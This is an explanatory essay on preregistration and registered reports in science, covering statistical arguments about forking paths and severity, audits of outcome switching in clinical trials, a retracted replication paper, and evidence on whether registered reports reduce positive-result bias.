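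Researchers can also run every reasonable analysis and report them all. In a specification curve, they plot the estimates from smallest to largest and mark the choices behind each one, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on a choice such as how to treat outliers. A multiverse analysis follows the same idea. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) describes one for a body of work on fertility, in which researchers had measured fertility in five ways, defined the start of a period in three and classified relationships in three. These and other choices gave 168 options. The essay argues that choosing just one analysis is a mistake and recommends analysing such a set together in a single statistical model.

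These curves show how fragile a result is, but they do not by themselves control the false positive rate. The 168 analyses use the same data, so if one is significant by luck, many others probably will be too. A researcher who decides which analyses are reasonable after seeing the results can also add weak ones that agree with the preferred answer, so it helps to register the list beforehand.

### Severity

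The argument so far is that preregistration keeps error rates accurate. The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives a more general account, based on what she calls severity. A claim has passed a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Thirteen successes in the planned nap experiment meet this standard fairly well, because 95% of the time a useless nap would have produced fewer. The pattern among the bad sleepers fails the standard, because a search for any striking pattern would often find one even if naps did nothing.

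Daniël Lakens, a psychologist, applied this idea to preregistration in 2019. He wrote that its goal is to let others evaluate "the capacity of a test to falsify a prediction" (quoted in Rubin, 2025, *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*). On this view, registration does not make a test severe. If a psychologist registered five uncorrected looks at the data, the false positive rate would be 14%, but readers could work that out from the plan. Without a plan, they might not know about the first four looks.

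Severity also explains why the data that suggested a hypothesis can sometimes test it well. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) gives the example of police searching a database for someone whose DNA matches a sample from a crime. They have no suspect until they see the match, but it can still be excellent evidence if the search was unlikely to turn up an innocent person. If the database holds a million people and the chance of a false match is one in a billion for each, a search of a million innocent people would produce a match only 0.1% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, the figure is 63%. The police thought of their hypothesis at the same point in both cases, so timing can't explain why one match is convincing and the other nearly worthless.

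Some statisticians reject the idea that evidence depends on what else might have happened. According to the likelihood principle, which many Bayesians accept, eighteen results mean the same thing whether the psychologist planned to stop at eighteen or stopped because the results looked good. Mayo points out that this is hard to reconcile with calls for preregistration, since the plan seems to become irrelevant once the data are in. In *The Torture of Straw Men*, Wagenmakers, a Bayesian, supports preregistration for a different reason. Researchers who test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it count the evidence twice, once in deciding that the hypothesis is worth testing and again in the test. He adds that a plan records how plausible the hypothesis seemed beforehand, which people are bad at remembering.

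### Weak theories

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that this concern with timing misses the real problem. In their view, how much we can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model represents the theory behind it. Suppose the psychologist's theory is that sleep "strengthens memories", without specifying how long a nap has to be, which memories benefit or by how much. If thirteen volunteers do better, the result gives the theory little support, because almost any other result would also have been compatible with it. The psychologist could register every detail of the experiment without making the theory more precise. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect writing plans to lead researchers to better theories.

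They are right that a plan cannot rescue a bad theory, and even defenders of preregistration accept this. An official at Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, replying on behalf of people who apply behavioural science to policy, called the point an important reminder that their work is only as good as the theories it draws on. But it does not follow that plans are unnecessary. A plan would have nothing to settle if the theory were strong enough to determine the outcome, the exclusions and the statistical model. It has the most to contribute when the theory is weak, because the researcher then has to make all those choices. Many tests are also not about theories. A drug trial tests whether patients on the drug live longer, and a false positive is harmful even if nobody knows how the drug works.

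### Valid tests without a plan

In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) dispute the statistical argument itself, denying that using data more than once invalidates a test. Even a t-test takes both the average and the standard deviation from the same data, and it works because statisticians know how the resulting number varies by chance. More generally, Devezer and colleagues argue that researchers can let the data influence almost any part of a test, including the hypothesis, if they account for that influence when calculating the error rate.

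One of their examples is a researcher who compares two groups and decides which one to call better only after seeing which has the higher average. With the ordinary one-sided cut-off, a z of 1.645, the researcher would get false positives 10% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the cut-off to 1.96 brings the rate back to 5%, with or without a plan. The psychologist made the same kind of correction by moving the cut-off from thirteen to fourteen.

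Devezer and colleagues also simulated a million experiments in which two populations did not differ. Researchers who had no plan and chose the direction of their test after seeing the data had the right false positive rate if they corrected for that choice. Without the correction, the rate doubled at some significance levels. Researchers who followed a registered plan that assumed normally distributed data also had too many false positives when the data followed other distributions. Devezer and colleagues conclude that a plan can give a bad analysis a "superficial veneer of rigor".

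Wagenmakers agrees that researchers can make a correction when they know what to correct for, but replies that in exploratory work they usually don't. Somebody who looks through data to see what turns up has tested an unknown number of hypotheses by eye, and no formula can adjust for an unknown number. This problem applies to the bad sleepers but not to the choice between two directions, since everyone can see that there were only two.

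The simulated researchers who followed a bad plan show that registration does not make up for a poor choice of method. They could have registered a test that does not assume normal data, such as the psychologist's simple count, or an alternative analysis in case the data were not normal. Planning like this is harder in fields where researchers build models. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* expresses reservations about preregistration as a record of the research process. Its author develops computational models of learning and reasoning, and could choose among many quite different kinds of model for a single problem. In such work, a dated log of what the modeller tried may be more informative than a plan that becomes obsolete when the first model fails.

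### Rubin's objections

Rubin goes further and argues that a forking path need not affect the error rate at all. If the psychologist tests twenty outcomes but makes a claim only about mood, the chance of wrongly finding an effect on mood is 5%. In his view, it is illogical to count the other nineteen tests because they concern other hypotheses. He is right about mood, but readers hear about mood only because that result was significant. If naps affect nothing, a psychologist who works this way will still have something to report 64% of the time. The disagreement is over whether an error rate should describe only the reported test or the whole process that selected it. Readers deciding which published findings to believe need the error rate of the whole process.

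Rubin also argues that Lakens and his colleagues were wrong to claim support from Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute theories. Popper measured the severity of a test by dividing the probability of the result given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. If background knowledge gives no reason to expect naps to help, thirteen or more successes have a probability of 4.8%. If the hypothesis raises this to 53%, the ratio is about eleven, whether the psychologist thought of the hypothesis before or after the experiment. Popper expected researchers to be biased and relied on their colleagues to criticise them. *Does Preregistration Improve the Interpretablity and Credibility of Research Findings?* (Rubin, 2020) offers "contemporary transparency" as the alternative to a historical record, which includes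 a clear rationale for the current hypothesis and analysis.

However, colleagues can only criticise what they can see. A clear rationale is also weak protection, because researchers can often explain a result in either direction, as Gelman and Loken showed.

Rubin's objection about deviations is harder to answer. Supporters of preregistration call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may depart from it for good reasons. But error rates describe what would happen over many repetitions of a study, and in some of those repetitions the researchers would meet different surprises and make different changes. Nobody knows how many, so nobody can calculate the error rate. Rubin concludes that readers learn no more about a test's severity from a plan that allows deviations than from no plan at all. He argues that this holds even when researchers follow the plan exactly, if they would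 have been willing to depart from it.

Readers can still learn something, although Rubin is right that the exact rate is unknown. If the psychologist reports one change, explains it and also gives the result of the planned test, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the change. Without a plan, they would not know about the change. Rubin accepts that a fixed plan works well where people understand their procedure thoroughly, as in industrial quality control, where testers know the smallest effect that matters and the cost of each kind of error. For the rest of science, how much his objection matters depends on how often researchers depart from their plans and whether they say so.

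## Whether researchers keep to their registered plans

Psychologists who registered their plans in the early years rarely followed them exactly. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) compared plan with paper for every article that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two of the 27 preregistered studies in those articles had no deviations. The researchers disclosed all their deviations in one of the other 25 studies, some in fifteen and none in nine.

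These figures include deviations of every size, and some of them may have been as harmless as Willroth and Atherton's failure to divide ages by ten. Changes to the hypotheses are more serious. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), an evaluation of sports science, cites a check of 459 registered psychology studies. Researchers left out a registered hypothesis in 52% of them and added an unregistered one in 57%. In sports science, more than two-thirds of the preregistered articles contained an unregistered hypothesis. Adding a hypothesis does no harm if the researchers label it as exploratory. Leaving one out is harder to excuse, because readers will not learn that the researchers planned another test, or that it may have failed.

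Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) examined 300 preregistered psychology studies and found that many plans lacked the methodological detail needed to follow them, and that researchers often deviated from their plans without disclosing it. Researchers who filled in a longer template with more questions tended to write plans that someone else could have carried out.

### Outcomes that disappear from clinical trials

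By October 2015, medical researchers had been registering trials for a decade, and many countries required it by law. That month, a group at the University of Oxford began to check whether those researchers reported what they had registered. The group read all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry if they could not find one. They then searched the paper and its appendices for every outcome listed in the protocol or registry entry.

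The group judged the papers by CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that all five journals were publicly listed as endorsing. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes after a trial starts if they disclose and explain the change in the paper. The group therefore counted only undisclosed changes as errors, and did not judge the reasons given for the others. They found errors in 58 of the 67 trials and wrote to the journal about each of those trials.

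| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
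| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

The percentages for the first two journals are based on very few trials. Across the whole sample, researchers kept to their primary outcomes, which matter most, much better than to their secondary ones. But in 19% of trials, the paper omitted at least one primary outcome. Researchers also added 365 outcomes without saying that they were new, and declared only about one new outcome in seven.

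Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the changes made treatments look better. They cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies. Eight of those studies had looked at this question, and they found that switching favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials. The reviewers thought the true figure was probably higher, because they often could not find out what else the researchers had measured.

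### How the editors replied

The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all twenty letters. Its editors wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT" and that they lacked the space to report every outcome. Lack of space is a weak excuse, since the average paper in the sample reported five unplanned outcomes. The editors also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and the registry entry, which took the Oxford group one to seven hours per trial.

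The *Journal of the American Medical Association* published none of the letters either. Its editors considered inaccurate registry entries more a problem for the people who run the registries. They also argued that researchers cannot always fit every secondary outcome into the main report of a trial. That argument is a reasonable explanation for missing outcomes, but it doesn't explain why researchers added others.

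The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected to the project in general terms, writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". They said that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor choices. CONSORT already allows researchers to correct such choices openly. The editors also said that registry entries are often vague or out of date, so they preferred to rely on protocols. They were right about some of the entries. For one trial, the Oxford group found three different lists of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began. When the group asked the researchers for one that the journal had described as available on request, the drug company Gilead Sciences replied that it was confidential.

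*The Lancet* published most of the letters the group sent it, but took an average of 150 days to do so, while giving readers only two weeks to submit one. The *British Medical Journal* issued a formal correction to one trial. *Annals* corrected its statement about the confidential protocol and began requiring researchers to submit protocols for publication, a change it said it had already planned. The 58 letters led to no other formal corrections. The workload and the rejections led the group to drop its plan to continue.

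The Oxford group also departed from its own protocol by adding two outcomes at the end of the study, and it disclosed this in two sentences of its paper. It acknowledged making two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. The group would have had no reason to write to the journals if other researchers had disclosed their changes in the same way.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Compulsory registration had therefore produced a public record of researchers' plans, but journals were not using it to hold researchers to them. Registration may still have changed results where a powerful funder was involved. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease from 1970 to 2012, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government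 agency. They included only projects that cost more than $500,000 a year. Researchers nearly always publish trials of that size, so unpublished studies could not distort the comparison much.

The sample contained 55 trials. None of the 30 published before 2000 had been registered beforehand, while all 25 published from 2000 onwards had. In the earlier group, 17 trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two (8%) in the later group. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the chance of success had stayed the same (p = 0.0005).

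Kaplan and Irvin suggest that the earlier researchers could measure many outcomes and present the most favourable as their main result. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not specify a primary outcome. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. Without registration, they might have made those outcomes their main results and presented nearly half of the trials as successes, which is not far from the earlier 57%.

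Many other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin considered several of them:

- **Harder comparisons.** A new drug is less likely to beat an effective treatment than a placebo. But researchers used placebos about equally often in both periods (60% and 64%).
- **Industry money.** Companies contributed funds or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. This should have made positive results more common.
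- **Weaker drugs.** Regulators had approved fewer new heart drugs since about 1998. But nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied.
- **Better ordinary care.** Patients in the control group were receiving better treatment than before, which left less room for improvement. Kaplan and Irvin could not rule this out.
- **Closer supervision.** NHLBI was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

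In their list of trials, the success rate also fell among those that counted heart attacks, deaths and similar events, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones. The fall is therefore not just due to a change in what trials measured. Most of the later trials counted such events, while 10 of the 17 early successes were on measurements such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than a patient's chance of a heart attack.

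The dates give more reason to doubt that registration caused the fall. The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had started by 1999, so their researchers must have registered them partway through. A plan registered at that stage can still guard against flexible analysis if nobody has seen the results, but it cannot have influenced the trial's design. Only one of those 18 trials showed a benefit. The figures for deaths also suggest that something besides the choice of outcome contributed to the fall, since death is hard to redefine. Treatments significantly reduced deaths from all causes in five of the earlier trials and at most one of the later trials, although this difference could easily be due to chance.

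Kaplan and Irvin accept that their design cannot show what caused the change. Registration probably explains some of it, but better care and closer supervision may explain a good deal too. The supervision would also have made it harder to switch outcomes quietly, because NHLBI funded the trials, helped to run most of the later ones and insisted on open data. Researchers in the Oxford sample had to satisfy only journal editors, several of whom did not think that switching mattered much.

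### Registration with and without detail

In psychology, where registration is usually voluntary, studies disagree about its effect on results. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) found much smaller effects in preregistered papers, with a median correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.36 in other papers. Positive results were also less common, at 64% compared with 79%. The preregistered group included some registered reports, but effects were almost as small in ordinary preregistered studies. Toth and colleagues later found a similar gap in positive results, 48% compared with 66%, though their preregistered group also included some registered reports.

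In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker and colleagues compared 193 pairs of psychology studies on related subjects. One study in each pair had earned a badge or a prize for preregistration, and the other was unregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often included a calculation of how many participants were needed.

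Registration can work even if registered and unregistered studies report positive results equally often, because larger samples in the registered studies also detect more real effects. Suppose that half of the effects psychologists look for are real. Unregistered researchers with small samples detect 53% of the real ones, as in the nap experiment, and flexible analysis gives them a false positive 30% of the time when there is no effect. They get positive results in 41.5% of their studies, and more than a third of those results are false. Registered researchers with larger samples detect 80% of the real effects and have a false positive rate of 5%. They get positive results in 42.5% of their studies, but only 6% of those are false.

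This could have happened among the 193 pairs, but the effect sizes make it less likely. Small studies that reach significance by luck or flexible analysis tend to overestimate effects, so more reliable studies should have reported smaller effects on average. The simpler explanation is that many of the plans were too vague to constrain the researchers.

Research in economics supports this explanation. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Such a collection can reveal p-hacking without evidence of what any particular researcher did. If researchers report whatever they find, results that just reach significance should be about as common as results that just miss it, but if many adjust their analyses until p falls below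 0.05, there will be a surplus of results just below 0.05 and a shortage just above it.

Brodeur and colleagues found no meaningful difference in p-hacking between preregistered studies and the rest. But economists often register a trial without a pre-analysis plan, which sets out their statistical methods, or with one that leaves most of the choices open. Registered studies with a complete plan showed significantly less p-hacking.

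Economists decide how much detail to put in their plans, so those who wrote complete plans may simply have been more careful. Carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because careful researchers are presumably also more likely to register, and registration alone made no visible difference. The result is also unsurprising, because a registry entry that names only a trial and its main outcome lets researchers choose the exclusions and the statistical model later.

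### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 John Protzko and sixteen colleagues published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* on whether better methods make findings easier to replicate. Four laboratories had spent six years looking for new effects in their own fields. When a lab found a promising effect, it ran a confirmatory study with a large sample, and then all four labs tried to replicate the result. Protzko and his colleagues reported that 86% of the replications of the labs' 16 discoveries succeeded, and attributed this to large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. By comparison, Tyner and colleagues replicated only 55% of the claims they tested in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

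The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that promotes preregistration, announced the paper in a post whose web address ended in "the reforms are working". The center's executive director, Brian Nosek, co-wrote the paper. According to the paper, the team had preregistered all its confirmatory tests, replications and analyses, including those for the project as a whole.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked for the plan behind the main claim and could not find one. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* (2024), they explain that the project originally set out to study a different question, whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink (the "decline effect"). One of the project's leaders confirms this in the Center for Open Science's *the decline effect*, and says the team built in every safeguard they could think of to rule out ordinary explanations such as p-hacking.

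A computer scientist who writes on Gelman's blog then searched the project's files. *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (Jessica, 2023) describes two analysis plans. The 2018 plan covered an analysis that appeared in the paper's appendix, and the 2019 plan covered exploratory analyses that did not appear in the paper. The team uploaded the analysis behind the main results about a year later.

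This mattered because the 86% depended on how the team defined a successful replication. They counted any replication that was significant in the predicted direction, even if it disagreed with the confirmatory study. They also counted laboratories' replications of their own discoveries. Each choice is defensible, but without a plan readers could not tell whether the team had made it before or after seeing how it affected the result.

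The journal retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. *Retraction Note* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024) lists the editors' reasons, which include the missing preregistration, outcomes selected by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting. All the authors agreed to the retraction because their statements about preregistering the overall project were incorrect, but they disputed the editors' other concerns. Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*, quotes them as saying "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors". The editors invited them to submit a new manuscript.

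The critics thought this was more than an embarrassing mistake. One wrote on Gelman's blog that the paper had obscured the project's original purpose and left some unhelpful results out of the main text. Jessica (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, reached a similar view after serving as a reviewer in the journal's investigation. She looked for registrations of the pilot studies, which the paper also mentioned, and found only a handful. Two of the paper's original reviewers had complained about the lack of information on the pilots, so the authors and the journal knew of that problem before publication.

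The team's explanation for the false statement is believable. The project had run for years and produced many separate plans, and each of seventeen people could easily have assumed that somebody else had registered the main analysis. The explanation does less to account for why the paper said so little about the decline effect. After the retraction, the 86% remains an exploratory result from a study designed to answer a different question. The retraction does not show that the 16 discoveries were false or that rigorous methods don't help.

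Bak-Coleman and Devezer could catch the error because the project's files were public and dated. Gelman pointed out in a comment on the second post that a great many published papers have similar faults and that journals almost never retract them. Few papers get this kind of scrutiny even before publication. *The Uptake of Preregistration* cites a study of 201 preregistered PLOS articles with public reviewer reports, in which only 18% of the reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration and 10% discussed how it related to the finished paper.

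## Registered reports: review before the results exist

Researchers who preregister a study usually write the plan by themselves, and journal reviewers seldom look at it afterwards. With a registered report, reviewers must approve the plan before the research begins and later compare it with the finished paper.

### The two stages of review

To publish the nap experiment as a registered report, the psychologist would first send the journal an introduction, a description of the method and an analysis plan. At this first stage, reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the experiment could answer it. They would probably object that eighteen volunteers are too few. The psychologist could then recruit more people before running the experiment, whereas in ordinary peer review the objection would come only afterward.

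When the editor and reviewers are satisfied, the journal gives the plan an in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the finished paper as long as the psychologist carries out the plan competently. The psychologist then normally registers the approved plan and collects the data. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, any later changes must be minor and need the editor's approval.

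At the second stage, the psychologist adds the results and a discussion. Reviewers check whether the psychologist followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. They cannot raise new objections to the method, and the editor cannot reject the paper because naps made no difference. The psychologist can still report the pattern among the bad sleepers, labelled as exploratory. To avoid publishing a botched experiment, the journal can ask for quality checks in the original plan, such as requiring the sleep monitor to show that most volunteers slept. These checks must not depend on the main result, or editors could use them to reject unwelcome findings.

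Under these rules, researchers, reviewers and editors have less to gain from a particular result. Publication no longer depends on a significant effect, so the psychologist has less reason to look for an excuse to exclude a volunteer whose data are inconvenient. Reviewers who dislike the result cannot reject the paper over a flaw they would otherwise have forgiven. Editors cannot choose papers for their exciting findings, though many journals still let them favor exciting questions at the first stage. Some pressure remains, because researchers may want their theories to be right and their papers to attract attention. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that papers with more positive results were cited more often, among both registered reports and standard papers.

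Registered reports differ from ordinary preregistration mainly in the journal's promise to publish. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) points out that preregistration alone does little to prevent publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones. A journal can still turn down a carefully planned study because the result is dull, and a researcher who expects this may never submit it.

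### From parapsychology to *Cortex*

The idea is much older than the current format. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested in 1966 that journals should judge research by its procedures alone. Michael Mahoney recommended something similar in 1976 after finding that reviewers were too easily swayed by a paper's results, according to the textbook chapter *Pre-registration and Registered Reports*. At about the same time, the parapsychologist Martin Johnson put the idea into practice at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published papers reviewed this way alongside ordinary ones for seventeen years.

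Parapsychology is a useful field for testing registered reports because, if nobody has psychic powers, the hypotheses were false in both registered reports and ordinary papers. A difference in results then cannot be due to authors saving their riskier hypotheses for one format. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the two formats and found circumstantial evidence that early review had reduced questionable research practices. However, more careful parapsychologists may have been more likely to choose early review.

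The modern format dates from 2013, when the neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced it at the journal *Cortex*. In *A vaccine against bias*, Chambers begins the story in 1999, when a journal rejected his first paper after one reviewer called the methods "solid" but the findings "not very important". Two psychology journals took up registered reports at around the same time as *Cortex*. One of them, *Social Psychology*, published a special issue of 15 replication articles. *Registered Reports* (Nosek and Lakens, 2014) is the introduction to that issue. Replications have remained common among registered reports.

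### How often the hypothesis fails

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard papers that tested hypotheses. To treat all the papers alike, they looked only at the first hypothesis in each. The results supported that hypothesis in 146 of the standard papers (96%) but in only 31 of the registered reports (44%).

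The 44% figure is roughly what psychologists with large samples and no flexible analysis should find if half of the effects they look for are real. If all psychologists get positive results at that rate, publication bias alone could explain the 96% in standard journals only if they published about one in thirty of their negative results. Publication bias may be that severe, but it seems more likely that some researchers also turned negative results into positive ones, by analysing the data flexibly or by rewriting the hypothesis to fit.

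In *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, Allen and Mehler (2019) counted the hypotheses that researchers had stated in advance in 113 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology. The data did not support 60.5% of the 296 hypotheses, whereas earlier estimates put the share of null results in the ordinary literature at 5% to 20%.

This comparison is weaker than the one by Scheel and her colleagues. According to Allen and Mehler's *Correction* (2019), one of their two sources for the ordinary literature is a survey of p-values in the tables and figures of leading science journals, which is not a count of hypotheses. Hypotheses from the same report also tend to succeed or fail together, so 296 of them provide less information than 296 separate studies would. Allen and Mehler call the comparison exploratory. The two studies also share some registered reports,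 so they are not independent.

### Whether the format causes the difference

These papers were not randomly assigned to a format, so registered reports could have more negative results because they include more replications, because authors use them for riskier hypotheses, or because they attract more careful researchers.

There is fairly good evidence that replications alone do not explain the high rate of failed hypotheses in registered reports. Researchers often repeat an experiment because they doubt the original finding, so many replications are likely to fail. But in Allen and Mehler's sample, 54.5% of the hypotheses in original research also failed, compared with 66.0% in replications. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, add that the gap Scheel and her colleagues found was similar for both kinds of study.

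They also cite a newer comparison by Liu and colleagues (2025), which left out replications. It found significant results in 63% of registered reports and 86% of standard papers, a gap less than half as wide as the earlier one. Syed and Frankenhuis advise caution because the data contain obvious coding errors. For example, Liu and colleagues recorded only 89% of the registered reports as preregistered, although all of them are by definition. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but all three studies found a gap in the same direction.

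None of the studies measured how risky the hypotheses were, and a researcher with a risky hypothesis might well prefer a journal that has promised to publish even a negative result. But if standard studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is probably generous, only 80% of them would get positive results even if every hypothesis were true. Riskier hypotheses could therefore account for at most 36 of the 52 percentage points between 44% and 96%.

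The best evidence on careful authors comes from a study of research quality by Courtney Soderberg, Tim Errington and colleagues, described in the Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). The team matched 29 registered reports with 57 standard papers. Half of the standard papers had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the other half covered similar topics in the same journals at about the same time. Each of 353 researchers reviewed a registered report and a matching paper, in random order. They rated the question and the method before reading the results, and the analysis, the findings and the paper as a whole afterwards.

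Registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The differences were substantial for the rigour of the method and analysis and for overall quality, but slight for novelty. Comparing papers by the same lead author partly answers the objection about careful researchers, but they may still save their best-designed projects for registered reports. The researchers could only partly disguise the papers, so reviewers may have recognised the format and rated it generously, although those who were neutral or sceptical about registered reports gave similar ratings. The Center for Open Science promotes the format, so it would be valuable for researchers with no stake in the format to repeat the study.

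In a larger comparison, O'Mahony matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers. The registered reports supported fewer hypotheses and more often shared data and materials. In a much smaller sample of 12 papers of each kind, only the standard papers showed signs that authors had written hypotheses after seeing the results. She concludes that the format seems to be working as intended, but that her study cannot show whether it caused the differences.

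A randomised trial could show this, but such trials are rare in research on scientific practice. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, covered 105 studies, of which only 5 were randomised experiments. In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek (2022) proposed a randomised trial of registered reports. The center has since piloted a more modest idea, described in *The Registered Revisions Project*. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, authors first submit a plan for the extra work, and the journal can accept the paper in principle before they carry it out. Seven journals took part, and by the end of May 2025 they had randomised 24 manuscripts and reached a final decision on five. This shows that journals can run such a trial, but there are too few results to show whether the policy works.

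The most recent overview, SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), comes from a June 2026 conference on improving psychological science. It describes the evidence as limited but identifies potential benefits for study quality, openness and the reporting of null results. It adds that these benefits may depend on how well reviewers and editors do their work, which researchers have hardly studied.

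### Whether the positive results are more reliable

Publishing more negative results does not by itself make the positive ones more reliable. Suppose a hundred honest studies produce 44 positive results and a journal publishes only those. Readers will greatly overestimate how often hypotheses succeed, but each of the 44 findings is just as likely to replicate as if the journal had published all hundred studies.

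*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) argues more generally that the chance of replicating a finding with a given p-value depends on how large the true effects in a field tend to be, and that publication bias does not change this chance. Significant findings can therefore replicate poorly even without publication bias or p-hacking. The paper also reports that findings from observational studies were more replicable than those from randomised trials because the observational studies had larger samples, even though they showed stronger signs of publication bias and p-hacking.

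If this is right, registered reports will improve replication rates mostly where they reduce p-hacking or where reviewers insist on larger samples at the first stage. Some journals do insist on this, and Allen and Mehler note that *Nature Human Behaviour* requires registered reports to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the effect being tested. But the studies comparing registered and standard papers looked only at what the papers reported and how reviewers rated them, and did not repeat the experiments to see which results would hold up.

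### Delay and lost flexibility

The first stage of review usually takes several months, and researchers cannot start collecting data until it ends. Allen and Mehler, who wrote about the format as early-career researchers, say that preregistration and registered reports "can easily double the duration of a project". That is a serious problem for someone on a two-year contract, especially if the journal also asks for a much larger sample. Medical researchers may also need an ethics committee to approve the same detailed plan, and each change the journal requests can send them back to the committee.

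Syed and Frankenhuis doubt that registered reports take longer overall. Researchers often submit an ordinary paper to one journal after another, whereas a registered report accepted in principle has a journal before the work begins. At *Cortex*, editors have rejected about 10% of registered reports at the first stage and none at the second, compared with about 90% of ordinary papers. Syed and Frankenhuis admit that nobody has good data on total time, partly because the right comparison is unclear. Even if the total is the same, registered reports put the delay before the work starts, which is worse for anyone whose funding, patients or subject won't be available later.

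Journals can shorten the wait if they find enough willing reviewers. In 2020, *Royal Society Open Science* set up a network of reviewers for COVID-19 research who agreed to review a plan within 24 to 48 hours. Nearly 900 scientists signed up, and the journal aimed to finish the first round in seven days. This pace may be hard to sustain outside an emergency, because reviewing a plan can be demanding. In interviews for *Between Gift-Giving and Accumulation*, one reviewer of registered reports said the work took a little more time, because reviewers have to think about how to fix a study as well as criticise it. Others found it more satisfying, because authors could still act on their comments.

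Registered reports suit some research badly. A scientist who does not yet know what to look for has no hypothesis for reviewers to approve, and Syed and Frankenhuis accept that truly exploratory studies may belong elsewhere. Planning can also waste effort. Allen and Mehler spent a long time preparing complicated analyses that they might never use, because the data could fail the preliminary checks. Without a registered report, a researcher would have run those checks before choosing the analysis.

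These drawbacks may help explain why few researchers use registered reports even though many journals offer them. By early 2022, more than 300 journals accepted registered reports, but only 94 had published a finished one. *PLOS One* introduced them in 2020 and has since published 62, according to *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale*. Over a slightly shorter period, it published 2,726 study protocols, which describe planned research without a promise to publish the results. In *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, Pick, Takola and colleagues report that uptake in their field is very low and that they found no research on how well the format works there.

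### What an outside reviewer adds

Pick and colleagues judge the evidence to be much clearer for registered reports than for preregistration alone. One reason is that *Preregistration in practice* found no fewer positive results among ordinary preregistered studies than among unregistered ones. The samples differ, so this is not a clean comparison of the two methods, but it suggests that a dated plan is less effective when nobody else has to approve it.

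Some of the benefits of registered reports don't require an advance plan. Rubin (2020), in *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?*, points out that journals can review finished studies with the results hidden. This addresses bias among reviewers and editors without delaying the research. But the authors already know the results when they write the paper, so they may have chosen the analysis, or even the hypothesis, to suit those results. Reviewers also see the design too late to improve it.

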